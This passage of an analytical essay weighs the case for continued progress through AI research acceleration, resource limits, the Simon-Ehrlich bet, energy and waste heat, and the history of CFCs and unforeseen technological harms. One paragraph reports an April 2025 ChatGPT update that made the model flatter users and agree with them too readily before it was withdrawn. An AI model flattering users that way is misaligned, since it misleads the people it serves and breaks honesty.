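OpenAI's figures for its own research are closer to everyday work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that by mid-August the company's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day.

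If every laboratory in the world gained that much help, and a day of an agent's work were as good as a day of a person's, research effort would be 4.1 times as large. Increasing the number of human researchers that much would take about 29 years at 5 percent growth a year. But the agents don't yet match people's work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Even a large one-off increase in effort would raise growth only for a while. For faster growth to last, the supply of AI research would have to keep expanding.

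Human researchers may also become the bottleneck. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

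Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks of experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 22 weeks instead of 40. Even if AI makes the thinking take no time, the project still takes 20 weeks, so a laboratory can at most double its output until somebody speeds up the experiments.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the whole economy, calling the slow tasks "weak links". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so the economy gains when machines take over more tasks. If automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the later growth in American business productivity would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they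 did.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and income becomes infinite around 2060. As with Roodman's curve, the model stops being usable at the point where it reaches infinity. The explosion occurs only when machines take over the last weak links. To identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, they asked ChatGPT, a step they themselves call "heroic".

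*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of choosing which hypothesis to test, a task that people must still do. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) finds the case for a slow start persuasive. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October. That result and the proofs Aaronson describes are evidence against the slowest forecasts for mathematics and software, where computers can do much of the checking. They are much weaker evidence about medicine, where a trial of a drug that takes three years to work must last at least three years, regardless of who thought of the drug.

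### Institutions, and growth that ended

Researchers also need somebody to pay them and a society that lets them upset existing arrangements. Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how growth came to sustain itself, with half of the prize going to Mokyr.

Mokyr distinguishes between knowing that a technique works and knowing why. For most of history, craftsmen found useful techniques by trial and error, and improvement gradually stopped because they had no theory to help them decide what to try next. In eighteenth-century Europe, scholars and craftsmen began to exchange what they knew, so that each discovery led to others. Mokyr adds that Britain had enough skilled mechanics to build what inventors designed, and that its elites mostly tolerated change.

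In 1992, Aghion and Howitt published a mathematical model of economic growth in which firms do research because a better product earns them a temporary monopoly, which lasts until a rival makes something better still. National output can grow steadily while individual firms keep failing. The model also reveals a weakness in this process, because leading firms have a strong reason to keep new rivals out.

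In *How Progress Ends* (2025), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that countries need decentralised institutions to explore new ideas and capable central organisations to spread the ones that work. The Soviet Union was good at building more steelworks of a known design but fell behind in computing, where nobody knew in advance which designs would succeed. Frey thinks progress stalls when a country keeps institutions that suited an earlier stage of development, and he worries about powerful incumbent firms in the United States and tighter political control in China.

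Growth has ended before in China. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), the Chinese printed with movable type, steered ships by compass and used paper money and gunpowder weapons. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, several times England's output in 1700, though later historians think the figure may be too high. Invaders from Manchuria took the north in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest by 1279. Later governments restricted sea trade for long periods. Economic historians led by Stephen Broadberry estimate that income per person was roughly 40 percent lower in 1850 than in 1020.

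A forecaster in 1080 who extended the trend in Chinese iron production would have been badly wrong, and could not have known it from the iron figures. Historians still disagree about why the growth stopped. Some blame the invasions, and others blame an examination system that sent the most talented young men to study the classics. Mokyr's theory suggests that the inventions would have run out anyway without a science to support them. We can't tell from the record which cause mattered most, because there are so few cases and historians choose explanations after they know the outcome.

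Progress is better protected today against obstruction by any one government, because dozens of rival countries do research and an inventor blocked in one can often work in another. This does not protect it against causes that affect all of them, such as slower population growth or a world war.

### Is continued progress a choice?

Crawford is optimistic because he thinks the progress of the last two centuries came from human effort, which people can continue, rather than from luck, which they should expect to run out. He also thinks pessimists have an unfair advantage in argument, because they can point to known problems while optimists have to appeal to solutions that nobody has found yet.

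Danaher similarly argues that it is rational to believe technology could help good prevail over bad. Whether it does depends partly on what people do together. Believing that they can succeed makes them more likely to act, and so more likely to succeed. Danaher concludes that people should adopt the belief and act on it.

Danaher's evidence for the third claim is about individuals. In the studies he cites, people with idealised views of their romantic partners tended to have better relationships, and patients with breast cancer or HIV who believed they had some control tended to do better. Some of these patients may have been hopeful because they were less ill. Applying the findings to societies is even harder, because a voter who believes in clean energy can't build a power grid the way a patient who believes in a treatment can decide to take it. Confidence can also make people relax, and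 Danaher, following the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, excludes optimism that lets people sit back and wait.

Even if all four claims are true, they are not a forecast. "We can succeed if we make the effort" gives people a reason to try, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how likely they are to make the effort and how likely it is to be enough. Danaher claims only that success is possible, "perhaps probable", so his view is a reasoned hope.

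Measuring research effort can partly predict future progress. Governments publish research budgets, and almost everyone who will be doing research in 2045 has already been born, so the number of human researchers is fairly predictable for the next two decades. The amount of research that AI will add is less predictable, and in Jones's equation it could matter more than everything else.

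## Do finite resources set a limit to the trend?

Even if research effort keeps growing, people could run short of metals, energy or places to put their waste. Lincoln Gordon (1976), a senior fellow at the research institute Resources for the Future, thought it beyond dispute that growth must stop somewhere. World population was then growing by about 2 percent a year, a rate that would have turned 4 billion people into 344 billion by 2200. But he saw no proof that any worldwide physical limit was close enough to affect policy, so the dispute is about which things are limited and how soon.

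### The World3 model

The best-known case that the limits are near is *The Limits to Growth*, a study sponsored by the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen and scientists. Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology carried it out. Their computer model, World3, links population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution, and simulates the years 1900 to 2100.

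Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, who later have children of their own, and more factories make more machines, some of which equip further factories. This kind of growth can reach a limit with little warning. If a water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond on day 30, it covers half the pond on day 29 and only 3 percent on day 25.

Other loops hold growth back, but they act late. Children take 15 to 30 years to become parents, so a population with many young people keeps growing long after families get smaller. Pollution can also take years to cause damage. Population and industry can therefore overshoot, or grow beyond what the planet can support. In World3's standard run, industry uses the richest ores first and then needs more and more of its machines to extract poorer ones. That leaves fewer machines for farming, health care and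 replacing worn-out equipment. Industrial output falls, then food production, and finally population.

In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows and colleagues concluded that if the trends of 1972 continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would then probably decline suddenly. They also thought people could avoid this by choosing to stabilise both. None of the book's graphs turns down before 2000, although critics have often claimed that it predicted resources would run out by 1990. It stated firmly, and correctly, that population could not level off before 2000. But the trends have not continued unchanged, as the population growth rate has halved since 1968.

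### Comparing the scenarios with later data

In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables, including population, food per person and pollution. A scenario counted as the closest fit for a variable if it matched the data better than the others did and came within 20 percent of the data's level and 50 percent of its rate of change. If scenarios tied, each counted as a closest fit.

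| Scenario | What it assumes | What happens | Times it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical patterns continue | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline as technology gets costlier | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and a limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

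In the two scenarios that fitted best, growth stops by about 2030. One then collapses and the other declines gently.

These counts are a weak basis for choosing a scenario. The data ended between 2015 and 2020, and the scenarios differ much more after 2020 than before. Small differences also decided some of the results. On human welfare, the technology scenario was judged the closest match because it missed the rate of change by 40 percent, while two others missed by 62 and 67 percent and fell outside the margin. Herrington warns that another year's data could reverse such a result. A scenario can evidently also match the record up to 2020 despite a badly wrong assumption. The technology scenario assumes that pollution emissions would be 10 percent lower in 2020 than in 2000, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by more than a third.

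*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) varied 35 of the World3 model's parameters to bring its output closer to the last 50 years of data. This reduced the combined error by 18 percent compared with the standard run. In the recalibrated version, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

Five of the eight data series fitted better after the adjustment, but food, human welfare and non-renewable resources fitted worse. The poorer fit for resources matters most because their depletion causes the collapse. The program also raised the share of working-age people in the labour force to 102 percent, which is impossible, so part of the better fit came from unrealistic values. Nebel and colleagues say that the timing of the peak is unreliable. They saw a possible turning point in the United Nations' human development index, which fell after 2019,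 but the fall came during the pandemic and the index has since reached a new high.

Neither study tested World3 against a model without limits. All four scenarios still showed growth for most of the period covered by the data, so extending the trends of 1990 might have matched the data about as well. As with S-shaped curves, measurements from the growth phase give little indication of where the ceiling is.

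In the 1970s, economists also objected that World3 contains no prices. Robert Solow argued that scarcity would make resources more expensive, so people would use less and find substitutes. Meadows and colleagues replied that some of their scenarios already assumed faster technical progress than any in history. Growth still ended in those scenarios, because overcoming one limit let the world grow until it reached another.

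### Five metals, ten years

Julian Simon agreed with Solow and offered a bet to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who had predicted mass famine. Ehrlich could pick any raw materials he expected to become more expensive. He and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

They worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in September 1980, for a total of $1,000. If the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. *Better lucky than good* (2022) compares Simon's position to a short sale, a trade that makes money when a price falls. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, if the metals became free, but Simon's possible losses had no limit.

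World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten prices fell by more than 60 percent, copper by about a fifth, and nickel and chromium only slightly. Ehrlich lost the bet and posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, recalculated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of these 99 bets, and the metals would have gained an average of 12.8 percent. He would also have won 59.5 percent of bets lasting 25 years. The decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 would have been the best.

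Ehrlich's majority in the 99 bets is weaker evidence than it seems because the ten-year periods overlap. For example, the bets starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine years. Only about ten periods are separate, and the data also end during a commodity boom. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately for each decade, Ehrlich and Simon each won about half the time.

The longer record supports Simon better than his bet does. The inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals are not very different from those in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel as it did then. Ehrlich had expected growing demand to outrun supply, and for these metals it didn't. But Simon also claimed that resources get cheaper in the long run, which flat prices do not support.

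His claim looks stronger if prices are measured in hours of work. Pooley and Tupy (2018) found that 50 basic commodities became 64.7 percent cheaper by this measure between 1980 and 2017, so an hour's average pay bought 2.8 times as much. However, this figure reflects everything that raised wages, not just the supply of resources. The starting date also makes the fall in prices look larger, because many commodities were expensive in 1980.

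A price bet is a poor test of scarcity over a short period because so much else affects prices. The New York Review of Books reported in the mid-1970s that copper rose from about $2,000 a ton in December 1973 to more than $3,000 in April 1974, then fell to about $1,500 by December. Speculators had traded heavily, while the amount of copper in the ground had hardly changed. Tin became cheaper in the 1980s partly because an international scheme to support its price collapsed in 1985. Prices also depend on what traders expect, so a shortage they fail to foresee won't show up in prices beforehand.

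Losing the bet did not change Ehrlich's mind. In a newspaper column, Donella Meadows quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich said he worried more about the planet's capacity to absorb human impacts than about metals. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 environmental trends, including global temperature. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself.

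### When prices prompt solutions

Simon is optimistic because he thinks shortages raise prices, which leads people to look for new supplies and substitutes. In the second edition of *The Ultimate Resource* (1996), he adds that those who fail bear the cost themselves, while the knowledge of those who succeed remains after the shortage ends. As a result, he argues, the price eventually falls below where it began.

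Iron ore is a good example of new supply. Reserves are the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow when prospectors find more ore or mining gets cheaper. The Hoover Institution gives world reserves as 19 billion tonnes in 1950. Over the next 50 years companies mined 37.6 billion tonnes, about twice that amount, and in 2000 reserves were 140 billion tonnes.

Substitutes are harder to predict. In the mid-1970s the economist Wilfred Beckerman expected telephone companies to replace copper wires with glass fibres, and they did. He was also excited about metal-rich nodules on the seabed, which still supply almost none of the world's copper half a century later. Simon's mechanism can work even if some ideas fail, as long as one of them succeeds in time.

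Rising prices help conserve a resource only if someone owns it or can charge for it. The owner of a copper mine who expects a shortage can leave ore in the ground and sell it later at a higher price. Nobody owned the cod off Newfoundland, so other boats could catch whatever one boat left in the sea, and higher prices encouraged everyone to catch more. Fishing technology kept improving until the collapse, which made the problem worse. Factory trawlers and sonar helped crews take about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and by 1992 so few cod remained that Canada closed the fishery.

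A stable climate is another resource that nobody owns. Suppose a power company could avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide for $40, and that tonne would do $100 of damage, spread over the whole world and the next few centuries. Avoiding it would leave people $60 better off in total, but the company would lose $40, so it emits the gas. The price of emitting doesn't rise as the climate gets worse, so the company has no financial reason to stop. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies amount to 6.4 percent of world output, most of which is damage that users don't pay for and tax they aren't charged.

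Governments can supply the missing price through a tax or by selling a limited number of permits, which gives inventors a reason to look for substitutes. In 2025 such schemes covered a little over a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, many of them at low prices. Simon's own conditions allow for this, because besides economic liberty and secure property, he wanted people to pay the full cost their activities impose on others. He thought governments should intervene much less often than people asked them to, but where they have not put a price on harm, his mechanism gives no reason to expect a solution.

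### Less metal per can

A second reply to the argument from limits is that people can get more value from less material. This is called decoupling. It is relative when output grows faster than resource use, and absolute when output grows while resource use falls.

The first aluminium drinks cans, introduced in 1959, weighed about 85 grams. Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business, says in Autodesk's *Is the consumption of natural resources decreasing despite economic growth?* that a modern can weighs less than a fifth as much. Packaging World's *Aluminum cans gain in sustainability* gives an average of 12.98 grams, so the metal in one early can would make six and a half modern ones. If people buy five times as many cans, total use of metal still falls by about a quarter, which is absolute decoupling, but if they buy ten times as many, it rises by about half and the decoupling is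 only relative.

People may buy more cans when cans become lighter and cheaper, just as they used more light when lamps became cheaper. A can also can't be made too thin, or it will burst. In the latest figures that Packaging World reports, the average can's weight fell only from 13.34 grams to 12.98, so most of the possible weight saving may already have been made.

Many countries have achieved absolute decoupling for carbon dioxide. The Global Carbon Project found in 2025 that 35 countries had cut their fossil emissions over the previous decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as in the decade before. Moving factories abroad doesn't explain all of this. In 2023 Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel counted the emissions from making imported goods and still found absolute decoupling in 11 rich countries between 2013 and 2019. But at the rates they achieved, those countries would take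 more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 percent.

The world as a whole has achieved only relative decoupling. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025. Even if they now fall, carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that it will keep building up until net emissions are close to zero. Stabilizing the climate therefore requires much more than absolute decoupling.

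There is weaker evidence that economies can grow while using less material. The UN Environment Programme estimates that people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of metals, minerals, fuels and plant matter in 1970 and 107 billion in 2024. The world economy grew about fivefold over the same period, so each dollar of output needed roughly 30 percent less material. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that resource use often grew more slowly than the economy but rarely fell while the economy was growing.

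Some rich countries appear to use less material than they once did, but much of the apparent saving comes from imports. An imported car is counted at its own weight, about a tonne and a half, which leaves out the ore and coal used to make its steel. When Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues included such materials in a 2015 study, they found that rich countries' material use had grown about as fast as their economies. But by the same measure, the European Union's use has been roughly flat since about 2010, even though its economy has grown.

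Carbon emissions are easier to cut than material use. A power company can sell the same electricity from a different source, and solar power has become cheap, but a house still needs material for its walls. However, people can in principle melt down a can and reuse the metal, whereas energy that has turned into low-temperature heat is of little further use.

### Four centuries of growing energy use

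Tom Murphy, the physicist who writes Do the Math, calculated how long energy use could keep growing. Energy use in the United States had grown by about 2.9 percent a year since 1650, but he used 2.3 percent for convenience, because that rate gives a tenfold increase every century. UC San Diego's later account of his work starts from current world use of 18 terawatts, or 18 trillion watts.

About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, almost 10,000 times current energy use. If energy use grew tenfold every century, it would match that amount in 400 years and exceed the Sun's entire output after about 1,300 years.

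People would have to stop sooner, because nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. The Earth stays at a steady temperature by radiating as much energy as it absorbs, about 122,000 terawatts, and a body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If people add *P* terawatts of heat and nothing else changes, the average surface temperature in kelvin becomes 288 × (1 + *P*/122,000)^(1/4).

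| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 180 | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 1°C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 10°C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 73°C |

The Earth's average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water after about 410 years of growth in energy use. Nuclear fusion would not help, because it also releases heat. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, since they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. But covering all the land on Earth with panels of 20 percent efficiency would yield only about 7,000 terawatts, enough for 260 years of growth.

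When growth would have to end depends much more on the growth rate than on the exact limit. A limit ten times as high would delay the end by only a century. At 1 percent growth a year, the surface would take about 950 years to boil. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies the same reasoning to any planet with a technological civilisation and finds that growth of about 1 percent a year would make it uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

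Murphy calls his assumptions "deeply flawed" and does not predict any of this. He argues that energy use will have to stop growing. Simon denied that there were any meaningful limits, and his defenders have two main replies.

Economic value can grow without more energy, since a better song or medicine may take no more energy to make than a worse one. In *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (Resilience, 2011), Murphy argues that this growth cannot continue forever. If energy use and energy prices stayed constant while the economy grew by 2 percent a year, a starting energy share of 8 percent of spending would fall to about 0.02 percent after 300 years. Murphy finds it absurd that anyone of modest wealth could then buy enormous amounts of something everybody needs.

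A fixed supply of energy would not necessarily end economic growth. If people kept getting richer, they would bid up the price of energy, as they do with land in popular cities. Energy would then keep a larger share of spending, and people could still value everything else more each year. But efficiency gains cannot sustain growth in physical services indefinitely. The laws of physics limit good white light to around 350 lumens per watt, about five times what compact fluorescents gave. Once lamps reach that limit, more light needs more energy. Lasting growth would therefore have to consist increasingly of things like better music, and physical limits don't determine whether people would keep valuing such things more and more.

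The other reply is that people can leave the Earth. According to Econlib, Simon thought it wrong to call resources finite because nobody can rule out using those in space. Factories in orbit could also radiate their heat away without warming the Earth. But space delays the limit only briefly if growth stays exponential. A civilisation that used the Sun's whole energy output after 1,300 years would need the energy of all the stars in the Milky Way about 1,100 years later. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so even explorers travelling at nearly light speed could not reach new stars fast enough.

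The physical limits apply on very different timescales. The atmosphere sets the nearest one, since about 25 more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the 2025 rate would make 2°C of warming likely. Energy use on Earth can grow at its historical pace for perhaps another two or three centuries. Metals have no comparable time limit because their atoms remain on Earth after use, though recovering them may take a lot of energy. Nobody has identified a physical limit to economic value.

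### Electricity for data centres

Shortages can hold back a technology long before any of these limits matter. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) reports that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November the International Energy Agency projected that this would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. The 2030 figure is an average of 0.11 terawatts, less than 1 percent of the energy people use today and less than a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

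Data center developers are struggling to get power. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) lists delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support, and developers will not build all of them.

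Simon's mechanism should work well on most of these shortages. Companies own and sell transformers and memory chips, so a shortage rewards whoever makes more. But new factories and power lines take years to build, and the delays could make a forecast for 2030 badly wrong without affecting one for 2060. The shortage of grid connections may take longer to fix, because regulators and local opposition can hold up a connection no matter how much a developer offers to pay.

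Extending the projected growth indefinitely would be the opposite mistake. If data centres' energy use rises from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours in five years, it will grow by about 16 percent a year. At that rate, data centres would use as much energy by about 2065 as all of humanity does now, and as much as all the sunlight reaching the Earth by about 2130. Their growth will have to slow long before then, even without delays in the supply of transformers.

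## Are the consequences of new technologies becoming harder to foresee?

People get warning of a transformer shortage because prices rise and deliveries slow down, but they get no warning of a side effect that nobody has thought of. Around 1930, engineers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants after checking them for the two dangers they knew about, poisoning and fire. In 1974, two chemists worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

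Some critics of technological optimism think new technologies are becoming more likely to have unforeseen consequences. If they are right, the long record of net benefit is a weaker guide to future innovations than it looks, because it comes from a time when the effects of inventions were easier to predict.

### Why people miss what is coming

The sociologist Robert Merton listed five causes of unintended consequences in 1936. People may not know enough, and finding out more takes time and money. They may reason badly. They may want an immediate result so much that they ignore its other consequences. They may act on a basic value without considering where that leads. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer, which encouraged them to organise and so helped to keep the forecast from coming true.

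Merton thought people often make the error of assuming that whatever worked before will work again, which is close to the optimist's inference from past progress. His list also helps distinguish leaded petrol from CFCs, which people often mention together. CFCs were a case of ignorance, whereas leaded petrol was mainly a case of wanting the immediate result, since scientists had warned of the harm before it became common. More research helps with ignorance, but it does little to stop people who know about the warnings and still choose the profit.

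In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge added a problem of timing. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming", as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem the Collingridge dilemma technological determinism* (2018). In response, Collingridge recommended technologies whose mistakes people can correct quickly and cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, revisits this advice for current debates about responsible innovation.

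In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson (2016) compares the dilemma with forty years of experience and finds that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks well, though usually late. For example, Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began cleaning them up. Control was easiest when a technology caused harm in a familiar way, even if the technology itself was new. A new kind of factory still gives off known pollutants that behave in known ways.

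Most of the hardest environmental disputes began when scientists discovered a new way for something to do harm. Parson's examples include Los Angeles smog, acid rain and the build-up of pesticides in animals' fat. The products responsible had often been in use for a long time before the discovery. CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years when chemists found the danger, so checking only new products would have missed it.

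### How CFCs went from safe to banned

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928, a General Motors team led by Thomas Midgley found a substitute, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC). Midgley demonstrated to the American Chemical Society in 1930 that the gas was neither toxic nor flammable by inhaling it and using it to blow out a candle. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids, and by 1974 they were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types.

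In 1973 the chemist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that CFCs were building up in the air, and wrote that this posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gases would end up. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in two reactions with ozone (O₃) and with single oxygen atoms:

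Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them reach the ozone layer.

Scientists had identified a mechanism for ozone loss but could not reliably predict the damage. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16 percent of ozone would eventually be lost, and in 1984 it lowered the estimate to 2 to 4 percent. In 1985 British scientists reported that the springtime ozone layer above their Antarctic station was two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. The models had left out reactions that occur on the particles of very cold polar clouds and speed up ozone loss.

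Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, in September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of these chemicals. But the gases last for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that, under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

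A single year's measurements are a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American oceans and atmosphere agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and says recovery remains on track. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles that year, and it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

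The treaty also had an unintended consequence. It exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators expected only 0.5 percent to escape and their use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that this use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 percent had escaped. The study estimates that this will delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. Without the delay, recovery would come in about 2066, so the study must measure recovery differently from the assessment that gives 2040 for most of the world.

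The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Both pessimists and optimists can cite the history of CFCs. Competent people tested the chemicals but missed their main danger for over four decades, and the ozone layer over Antarctica will need most of another four decades to recover. But scientists identified the danger 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a little over two years after that report.

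The conditions for responding to ozone depletion were unusually good. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. The chemistry was also favorable, because CFCs release chlorine, which destroys ozone much less efficiently than bromine does, atom for atom. Paul Crutzen said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a severe ozone hole could have opened worldwide in the 1970s, before chemists understood the cause. The Montreal Protocol's success is therefore good evidence that societies can correct a slow global harm, but weaker evidence that they would have corrected a faster one.

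### Scale and speed

The argument that consequences are becoming harder to predict combines four claims, about scale, speed, coupling and novelty.

Scale matters because some effects don't appear in small trials. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has only about a 26 percent chance of including anyone harmed, but 100 million users will include 10,000 such people. No test on a single refrigerator could have revealed ozone loss. Strong evidence shows that human activity now affects global systems, most clearly through carbon dioxide. Parson expects more risks of this kind as people put more pressure on natural processes that scientists have not fully explored. But scale mainly increases the harm a surprise can do, and some global effects are foreseeable. Scientists described the warming effect of carbon dioxide in the nineteenth century.

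There is good evidence that technologies spread faster than they used to. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Faster spread leaves less time to notice slow harms before many people are using a technology. Suppose a product does damage only after ten years of use. By the time the first users are harmed, the number of users will have grown fourfold if it doubles every five years, or about a thousandfold if it doubles every year.

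Speed can also help people correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Hundreds of millions of people were using the product, complaints appeared almost at once, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later admitted that some of its testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Fast spread is dangerous when the harm is slow to appear or hard to undo, as when a gas has reached the stratosphere and nobody can remove it.

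### Coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument about coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He started from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it had closed. Other instruments misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

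Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have accidents that nobody predicted, however careful the staff are. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators don't expect and may not be able to see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure causes the next before anybody can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others. Adding safety devices may not prevent these accidents, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

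Nuclear power and aviation have nevertheless been much safer than Perrow's theory led many people to fear. Parson notes that fatal aviation accidents have declined for decades. He cites an estimate that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster will eventually cause about 4,000 cancer deaths, while pollution from American coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. He attributes the two industries' safety to backup systems, a fairly small number of competent operators and wide agreement that the dangers needed strict control. These measures work even when engineers can't predict which failure will come next. Parson accepts that a few decades may be too short to judge very rare disasters. Perrow's theory is also difficult to refute, since it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often.

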